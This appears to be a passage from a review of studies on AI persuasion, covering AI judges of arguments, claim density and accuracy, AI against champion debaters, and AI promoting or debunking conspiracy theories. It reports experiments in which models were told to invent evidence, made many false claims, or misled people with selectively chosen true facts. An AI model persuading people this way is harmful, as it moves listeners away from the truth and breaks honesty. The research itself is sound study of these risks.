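Both results can hold because the correlation compares people, whereas O'Keefe's test compares messages. Suppose three people rate message A at 3, 5 and 7 for persuasiveness, and their attitudes afterwards are 2, 4 and 6. Three others rate message B at 2, 4 and 6, and their attitudes are 3, 5 and 7. Across all six people, ratings and attitudes correlate at 0.83. But A's average rating is higher (5 against 4), while the average attitude is more favourable after B (5 against 4), so a designer who trusted the ratings would pick the less persuasive message. The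 correlation may arise because people who already favour the cause rate any message for it more highly.

Ratings may still be useful despite the 58% figure. With 151 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true hit rate could be as high as 66%. When two messages have nearly equal effects, chance also largely determines which one measures as more persuasive, so even a perfect rating would often seem wrong. Ratings may work better for telling a good message from a terrible one, but they are weak evidence for choosing between two competent drafts.

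The Reddit forum ChangeMyView records persuasion outside the laboratory. Users post an opinion, invite challenges, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) built 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, in which one reply directly earned a delta and the other did not. Of the nine textual features they examined, reply length was the strongest positive predictor of a delta, with an odds ratio of 1.46. Links to outside sources and content that was new relative to the original post also predicted deltas, with odds ratios of about 1.15 each.

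The longer arguments that annotators prefer therefore also tend to be more persuasive, at least among people who have asked to have their views challenged. Length itself may not be the cause, because a writer with a better case may have more to say.

### AI models as judges

AI models now do much of this scoring because they are cheaper than people. Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models rate 631 of the same speeches, using the instructions that Project Debater's annotators had followed. The best model, GPT-4.1, ranked the speeches much as people did (its rank correlation with the average human score was 0.66). Some models agreed with individual annotators as well as those annotators agreed with one another.

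The stronger models still gave lower scores than people, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5, as human annotators did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. A developer who used these scores as a reward would exaggerate the gap between strong and weak speeches, even though the ranking is roughly right.

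Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five of the AI judges they selected rated these above the human experts' speeches, but no people rated the new speeches, and the experiment did not measure persuasion. One judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may have given them higher scores because it is closely related to GPT-4.1, though models from other companies also rated them higher. Style may also have affected the scores, since GPT-4.1 wrote orderly paragraphs while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

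In 2026, Ocampo and colleagues got similar results when they tested how well AI judges reproduce human ratings. They had 12 openly available models compare pairs of arguments separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* at γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The best AI judge, Llama-70B, agreed with human choices at κ = 0.49, and its scores correlated with human-derived ones at 0.33 to 0.48. Only one worker had judged each pair, so we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

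In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of human annotators on which argument was more persuasive in 72% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in only 56%. The comparison favors the AI because a majority's choice varies less than one person's. Experts disagreed just as much in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where two law graduates picked the argument more likely to persuade a judge and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates still rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the AI judges did.

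AI judges do much worse at predicting real changes of view. Chen and colleagues had eight models play the ChangeMyView poster and decide whether each reply changed their mind. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with κ between 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Some mostly missed real changes of view, while others predicted changes that never happened. The models were also less likely to accept replies that brought in new content, whereas people were more likely to. Part of the error may come from the record, since a poster might never have read a reply that got no delta.

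*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result from the same kind of data. An AI judge's scores for a reply's effect separated replies that earned a delta from those that did not. However, this judge scored whole dialogues and seems to have seen how the user responded. Recognising that someone has changed their mind is much easier than predicting it from the argument alone.

Adding more AI judges may not fix the errors, because the judges share them. The eight models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with one another much more than with people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a research competition on AI debate, also found strong agreement among leading models, which model family partly explained. Accuracy estimates based on that consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for the maxim of Quality, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers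 should say only what they believe and have evidence for.

Even an AI's own rating of what convinces it can differ from what sways its answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), researchers gave models a question with two conflicting paragraphs and recorded which paragraph the answer followed. They also asked the models whether they found each paragraph persuasive. The two measures had little correlation.

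*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published methods of measuring how persuasive AI models are, using the same 15 models for each. Some methods score a text, while others measure whether a listener simulated by an AI changes its stated belief or behaviour. Across the eight reliable methods, the average correlation between two methods' rankings of the models was only 0.25. Refusals explain some of the disagreement, because a model that declines to manipulate scores zero. Leaving out refused attempts raises the average to 0.34.

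One text-scoring method, in which an AI judge compares written rationales, correlated at 0.85 with the average ranking from the other methods. Scoring texts can therefore indicate which models do well across many tests, though general capability explains part of the agreement. Most of the agreement came from the weakest models, which ranked near the bottom under nearly every method. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

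## Does an AI that supplies more information persuade more?

In San Francisco in 2019, the audience learned more from the AI but moved towards its human opponent's side. Newer AI systems are more persuasive than people in text conversations, and they are most persuasive when they supply the most information.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these participants and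 a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved opinion by 8.3 points. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points. Two established techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Tailoring the argument to each participant added less than half a point on average.

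Hackenburg and colleagues then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. An AI model did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Across every condition in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' training.

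These figures are correlations, because the researchers randomised the instruction rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts changes much else about a conversation. Another result suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's belief, had other models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of that gain. The rest presumably came from better-chosen claims or from something other than claims.

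### More persuasive and less accurate

A model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and 81% scored above the midpoint of the scale. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

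| Change to the AI | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Llama models: choosing replies by predicted belief change | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models: training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Largest Llama model: told to use fabricated information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

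The last row is evidence that false claims are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the AI persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up.

The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. A participant would therefore receive roughly 15 accurate claims instead of 5, and between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

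### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed a UK policy by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments on attitudes, they followed the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in 2025.

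| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

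All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

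In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and read the instructions it had followed. They also saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, within the margin of error. When each group of debaters was compared with the AI conversations in its own experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

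Limiting the AI's speed and length eliminated its lead. Elite debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In some conversations, the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message. The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way).

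This reverses the 2019 result, but the studies differed in more than the quality of the AI. Natarajan spoke to the same audience as Project Debater and could rebut its arguments, whereas each participant in 2026 heard from one persuader, with no opponent. The newer systems could also respond to each participant's own objections. Finally, most of the 2019 audience already agreed with the machine, and the 2026 systems had a smaller lead among participants who started with relatively high support for the policy (3.7 points) than among those who started with relatively low support (8.7 points).

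### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Limiting the AI cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. After each conversation, participants rated their partner on several 100-point scales. The limit lowered the AI's ratings for argument strength and for how much participants felt they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human. The limit therefore mostly affected how informative the AI seemed.

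Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the effect on attitudes with an R² of 0.89. R² is the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for. Counting only accurate claims lowered R² to 0.75, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed to persuasion. In a separate analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

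Much of this evidence is correlational as well. The researchers randomly assigned the limit on the AI, so the limit did cause the loss of persuasion. But it changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The debaters' rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better, so the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation.

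Hackenburg and colleagues leave the mechanism open and offer three possibilities:

- Each claim may add a little persuasion of its own.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing.
- People may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

They also suggest that long, instant messages leave people less time to think of counter-arguments. But attitudes formed with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'.

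A listener has a good reason to change their mind if they find the one argument that answers their doubt, but not if they are just impressed by the length of the list, since an advocate for the opposite side could have produced an equally long one just as easily.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If asked to rate informativeness, these participants would therefore have given about as much credit for a false claim as for a true one.

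### Removing one ingredient at a time

We can find out more directly what persuades people by removing parts of a conversation and seeing whether the effect remains. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with AI systems that argue people out of conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the AI's arguments.

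In the first experiment, the full conversation with GPT-4 lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. Seven other groups each had one feature changed.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
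| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 points |
| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. Across the conversations, belief fell further when the AI's first message contained more evidence and cited more sources. Rapport and storytelling made no detectable difference. Participants who changed their minds credited the facts and logic most often.

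The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant's belief. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, while conversations on unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs, had almost none. In the 2025 political experiments, a static 200-word message had between about two-thirds and 70% of the effect of a conversation. In both settings, most of the effect did not require a conversation.

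The first experiment does not isolate the effect of facts, because the instruction to avoid facts also removed citations and reasoned argument. Its groups were also too small to reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. The other six changes probably did not halve the effect, but any of them could have reduced it somewhat.

### How a shorter answer could work as well

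Halving the length of the AI's responses did not weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, but limiting their length and speed reduced its effect on policy attitudes by 4.2 points. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the cuts differed so much in size.

When told to be brief, the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, but the number of claims fell only from 26.2 to 17.7. GPT-4 mostly cut the friendly and rhetorical material and kept the evidence. In the debater experiments, the limited AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900, and its claims fell by two-thirds. It also had to wait a minute and a half before each reply, which the brief AI did not.

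A rough calculation shows how small a loss to expect from brevity. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so that the same proportional cut always costs the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 cost 4.2 points. Going from 26.2 to 17.7 should then cost

4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points.

Costello and colleagues could not reliably have detected a loss that small. Their 95% interval runs from 1.5 points less persuasive than the full-length version to 6.9 points more, so the predicted loss is at its edge. The 2025 figure of 0.30 points per claim would predict a loss of about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval. The comparison is loose because the researchers counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief, but it gives some reason to think the amount of information alone matters less for conspiracy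 theories.

The amount of information may matter less for conspiracy theories than for policies. People often believe a conspiracy theory for a few specific reasons, and one good explanation of each may account for most of the persuasion. Support for a policy can rest on many considerations, so a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that matters to the listener. Costello and colleagues similarly suggest that the right counter-evidence may matter more than the amount. Testing this explanation would require varying the number of claims and their relevance separately, which neither team did.

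### Changing an attitude and getting someone to act

Information is less useful for getting people to act on a political cause. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

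In the first experiment, telling the AI to use facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, but made no difference to signing. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the same fact-heavy approach was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the AI combine all the others, which included asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and building up from small commitments to larger ones.

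Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, this rating correlated at 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. Unlike in the Project Debater events, the informativeness rating strongly predicted belief change, but it did not predict whether people would sign.

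The lack of correlation with signing is uncertain, because the eight strategies in the second experiment had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for any rating to predict, and eight points are few for estimating a correlation. A further analysis still supports the distinction between changing attitudes and getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who had. Existing supporters don't need to be convinced, so more evidence may do little to make them sign.

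Some kinds of information may work better than others. In the final experiment of the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers ask participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They instructed the AI to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants also rated the AI as more informative, saying it had taught them more. The experiment didn't include an AI that avoided giving information, so it can't show that the information caused the larger increase. Participants rated the AI furthest above the canvassers on helping them plan their donation and drawing them into a commitment.

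### How long the effect lasts

Most of the AI's effect on policy attitudes disappears within a year. In September 2026, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months for both the AI and the canvassers.

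In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. The later study found that 14% remained after a longer period, which is compatible with a steady decline. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to last longer, since Costello and colleagues report that the reduction in belief in their earlier work persisted for two months without substantial change. This may be because people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week but rarely hear more about a conspiracy theory they gave up.

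The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that the immediate results did not come only from participants telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since that kind of politeness is unlikely to last for months. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

### When people choose what they hear

In all these experiments, the AI argued an assigned side to people who stayed to hear it. Users who control what they read can avoid much of what might change their minds. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, built a tool in which several GPT-4 characters, such as a teacher or a small business owner, debated a controversial question. Forty university students explored eight topics, four with this tool and four with a search engine that displayed articles for and against side by side. An eye-tracker recorded what they read.

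The typical participant showed no net change in views with either system, and the small average shifts did not differ reliably between the two. One participant called the search engine's articles trustworthy but added, "I don't think it's going to affect my opinion." Users could choose and edit the characters, and on average they chose about one more who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose more opposing characters tended to change their views more.

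The study was small, used a model that is now old, and presented both sides, so it is a poor test of how persuasive an AI can be when it is used to persuade. A balanced debate should also produce little net change in the views of reasonable readers. The study's more useful finding is that people given a choice tended to choose the company of those who agreed with them.

### Would it work outside an experiment?

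Researchers disagree about how much of this persuasion will happen in ordinary life. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI persuasion "are likely to outstrip reality". They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will matter more because it makes political content and surveillance cheaper for groups with few resources and lets states build their preferred narratives into the technology.

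The experimenters concede much of this. Their participants were paid, and conversations in the debater study lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges for the same fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests they found the discussion interesting, although they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its effect on each person, so reach may matter more than skill. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the experiments, also calls the real-world impact uncertain.

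However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns have begun using AI to text with voters. These people don't need to be recruited and paid. Studies have not found that telling readers an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, so public awareness may offer little protection.

Both sides could be right about the part they address, because the total effect depends on how many people the AI reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them. If 2% of an electorate had one conversation like those in the debater study, and the effect shrank to 1.9 points, the average attitude across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points. If half of the electorate did, it would move by nearly a full point. The experiments estimate the effect on each listener well, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people would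 choose to listen.

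## Do people who feel informed end up closer to the truth?

Participants in the political conversations barely noticed which claims were false, but those AIs argued about policy, where neither side is simply correct. Conspiracy theories allow a stricter test because most of them are false, so an AI that makes people believe them moves those people away from the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults.

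Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with reasons for and against believing it. As in *Just the Facts*, they rated their confidence in a one-sentence AI summary of the theory from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to talk to an AI told to argue for the theory, and the other half to an AI told to argue against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side. Participants typically sent four or five messages, then rated the theory again and answered questions about the AI.

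Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had retrained to rarely refuse requests. An AI model with web access later scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Study 1 | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Gave information I had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
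| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a 7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| False claims among those supporting its side | 26.5% | 11.8% |

The AI that misled people more therefore got better ratings for information and argument. Someone who starts at 55 on a false theory has a Brier score of 0.30, where lower is better. After an average conversation with the debunking AI, the score improves to 0.18. After one with the promoting AI, it worsens to 0.47, far above the 0.25 for always answering 50.

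The theories ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which is still disputed, so believing a theory more strongly did not always mean moving away from the truth. Because each participant used only one AI, the averages show that the promoting AI seemed more informative, but not that the people who felt best informed were the most mistaken.

### Why the misleading AI seemed more informative

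Costello and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher ratings. A case for a conspiracy theory may surprise people, and surprising material feels more informative. Participants had also picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement while the promoting AI affirmed it.

Surprise at the conclusion cannot explain why the debunking AI scored lower, because the design made the two conclusions similarly surprising. The debunking group started at 55 on average, and random assignment should have put the other group close to that. For a person at 55, learning that the theory is true carries 0.86 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.55), and learning that it is false carries 1.15, so the debunking AI's conclusion was slightly more surprising.

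Surprise at the details is a more plausible explanation. In one Study 1 conversation, a participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI cited "classified documents" and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99. Many people already know the official account of a famous event, but few know the obscure evidence that believers cite, and nobody can have heard evidence that the AI has just made up. Participants rated how much information they "had not heard before", which measures novelty, so a high score for an invented document was an honest answer.

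The evidence that agreement explains the ratings is mixed. The gap in how collaborative the AIs seemed fits the idea that people like being affirmed. But if being agreed with improved ratings generally, the promoting AI should also have seemed less biased, and participants rated the two AIs about equally on that. The screening also selected people with reasons on both sides, so each AI affirmed some of what a participant thought and challenged the rest. Comparing participants who started below 50 with those who started above it would be a better test, since only the second group leaned towards the theory.

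A third possibility is that, because the belief question came first, people who had changed their minds rated the arguments highly to justify the change. That could have raised both sets of ratings, but it can hardly explain the gap between them, since the two AIs changed people's beliefs by similar amounts.

The same pattern appeared in Study 2, which replaced the retrained model with the standard GPT-4o and left OpenAI's safeguards in place. The standard model argued for the theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one, and the promoting version again got higher ratings for new information and argument strength.

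### What favoured the truth

Average effects were about equal in the two directions, but very large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of them, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for their theory. Costello and colleagues think that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they call for more research. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who starts at 55 can fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. The researchers also made the comparison of large changes after seeing the data.

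Corrections worked well. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript and told to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and in Study 2 it ended 3.2 points below.

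This correction took place under ideal conditions. Outside an experiment, people seldom learn that a speaker has deceived them or meet a corrector who knows exactly what they heard. Even so, the correction left people with stronger belief than a direct rebuttal did. Participants in Study 1 who heard only the debunking AI ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, about 6 points lower than those whom one AI had misled and another had corrected.

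We don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them in the same session. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reported that the effect of debunking lasted two months, but that finding may not apply to promoting false beliefs.

#### Telling the AI to be accurate

Study 3 repeated Study 2 with one change to the instructions. The AI no longer had permission to invent evidence and had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

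| Study | Belief when the AI argued for | Belief when the AI argued against | Average claim accuracy, for and against (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: retrained GPT-4o | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 and 89 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 and 91 |

When both AIs had to be accurate, the promoting AI's effect fell to about a third of the retrained model's, or 40% of the standard model's, while the debunking AI's effect fell only slightly. This is the paper's best evidence that truth has a persuasive advantage, at least under that requirement.

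The promoting AI raised belief by less for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations it did not really argue for the theory. Often it opened in favour, then listed accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Across this 15%, belief fell by 14.4 points. If the overall average was +4.8, the other 85% of conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points. So roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 came from the AI changing sides, and the other half from weaker persuasion when it stayed on its assigned side.

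Those 8 points also show how far accurate claims can mislead. An AI can select suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, the promoting AI did not depend on false claims. In the quarter of Study 1 conversations with the most accurate claims, it raised belief by 13.4 points, almost exactly its average. Someone checking the claims one at a time would have found little wrong with many of these conversations.

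Study 3 has weaknesses as an experiment. The researchers did not preregister it separately, and they recruited its participants separately from those in Study 2, who were about 11 years older on average. The debunking effect was stable, however, so the difference in samples is less likely to explain the result.

#### Refusals and public posts

Study 4 tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on 1,272 people, and again allowed the models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 stood out for refusing to argue for the theories. Refusal protects the listener, but it comes from the developer's training, and someone who wants a persuasive case for a conspiracy theory can choose a different model. Refusals also lower the measured effect of promotion without making any argument for a theory less convincing, because the main analysis kept every conversation in its randomly assigned group.

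Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five AI models scored every post on a scale from opposing the theory to supporting it. The researchers multiplied each post's position relative to neutral by the stated likelihood of sharing. On this measure, debunking changed what people would say in public more than promotion did, so the overall effect favoured the truth. A plausible reason is that endorsing a conspiracy theory can embarrass a person in front of friends, while rejecting one seldom does. Because nobody would see the posts, the measure captures intentions at most.

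### Felt learning and tested learning

Costello and colleagues measured belief, trust and impressions of the AI, but did not test what participants knew. Education researchers have compared how much people feel they have learned with their test results.

The best-known comparison comes from introductory physics courses at Harvard. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes. Both groups received the same content and handouts, and the instructors did not promote either method. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students at the lectures agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel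 like I learned a great deal from this lecture". The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester, for a total of almost 150 students, and got the same result.

Students found the lectures easier to follow, but ease is a poor guide to learning because the effort of working something out helps people remember it. A chatbot that writes clear, confident explanations on request could give people the same impression of having learned as a polished lecturer does.

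Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026), in *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, found some evidence that people can rate a tool more highly yet score lower after using it. They had 124 people study cell division from a biology textbook. One group used a chatbot that answered in text, another used a chatbot that also showed the book's diagrams, and a third used a search tool that highlighted relevant passages. Participants rated both chatbots as easier to use, more engaging and clearer than the search tool. But on a ten-question test, the text-only chatbot group scored lowest, with 6.55, compared with 6.77 for the search group and 7.24 for the group whose chatbot showed diagrams.

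The difference in scores between the text-only chatbot group and the search tool group could easily be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that better ratings did not come with better scores. Seven of the ten questions involved images, which put the text-only group at a disadvantage. In the survey, people also rated their experience, not how much they thought they had learned.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) compared how much participants felt they had learned with how much they improved on a test. Among participants who improved equally, those with access to a language model rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than those without it. Either the AI inflated the feeling of learning, or it taught something the test didn't measure.

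Reading explanations may make people more confident even if they don't think enough to learn from them. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations about political issues between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India, measuring the users' knowledge and confidence before and after. Users gained more confidence when more of the chatbot's text consisted of explanation, and signs of reflection in their messages accounted for only part of this link. Users' engagement, which the researchers inferred from words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty, accounted for the entire link between explanation and gains in knowledge.

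That study did not randomise the amount of explanation, so people who were already gaining confidence may have prompted the chatbot to explain more. The chatbot also had instructions to guide users through the test questions without giving the answers. An ordinary chatbot would have given them, and a passive reader might then have learned some facts.

#### When people learn more than they feel

People can also learn more without feeling more capable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and a week later they were still 3.9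 points ahead. They enjoyed the work somewhat more but felt no more skilled or effective, with a difference of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 10.

After the second test, students also estimated how much AI had helped or would have helped their score. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points on average, close to the true effect. Those who had not been allowed to use it guessed 25.5 points, more than six times the true effect. Using AI seems to have corrected students' expectations, although large individual errors in both directions can still average out to an accurate guess. Both groups also underestimated their scores, guessing that they had answered under 38% of the questions correctly when the true figure was 51%.

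How students used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage on the later test. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays at first, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. The students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

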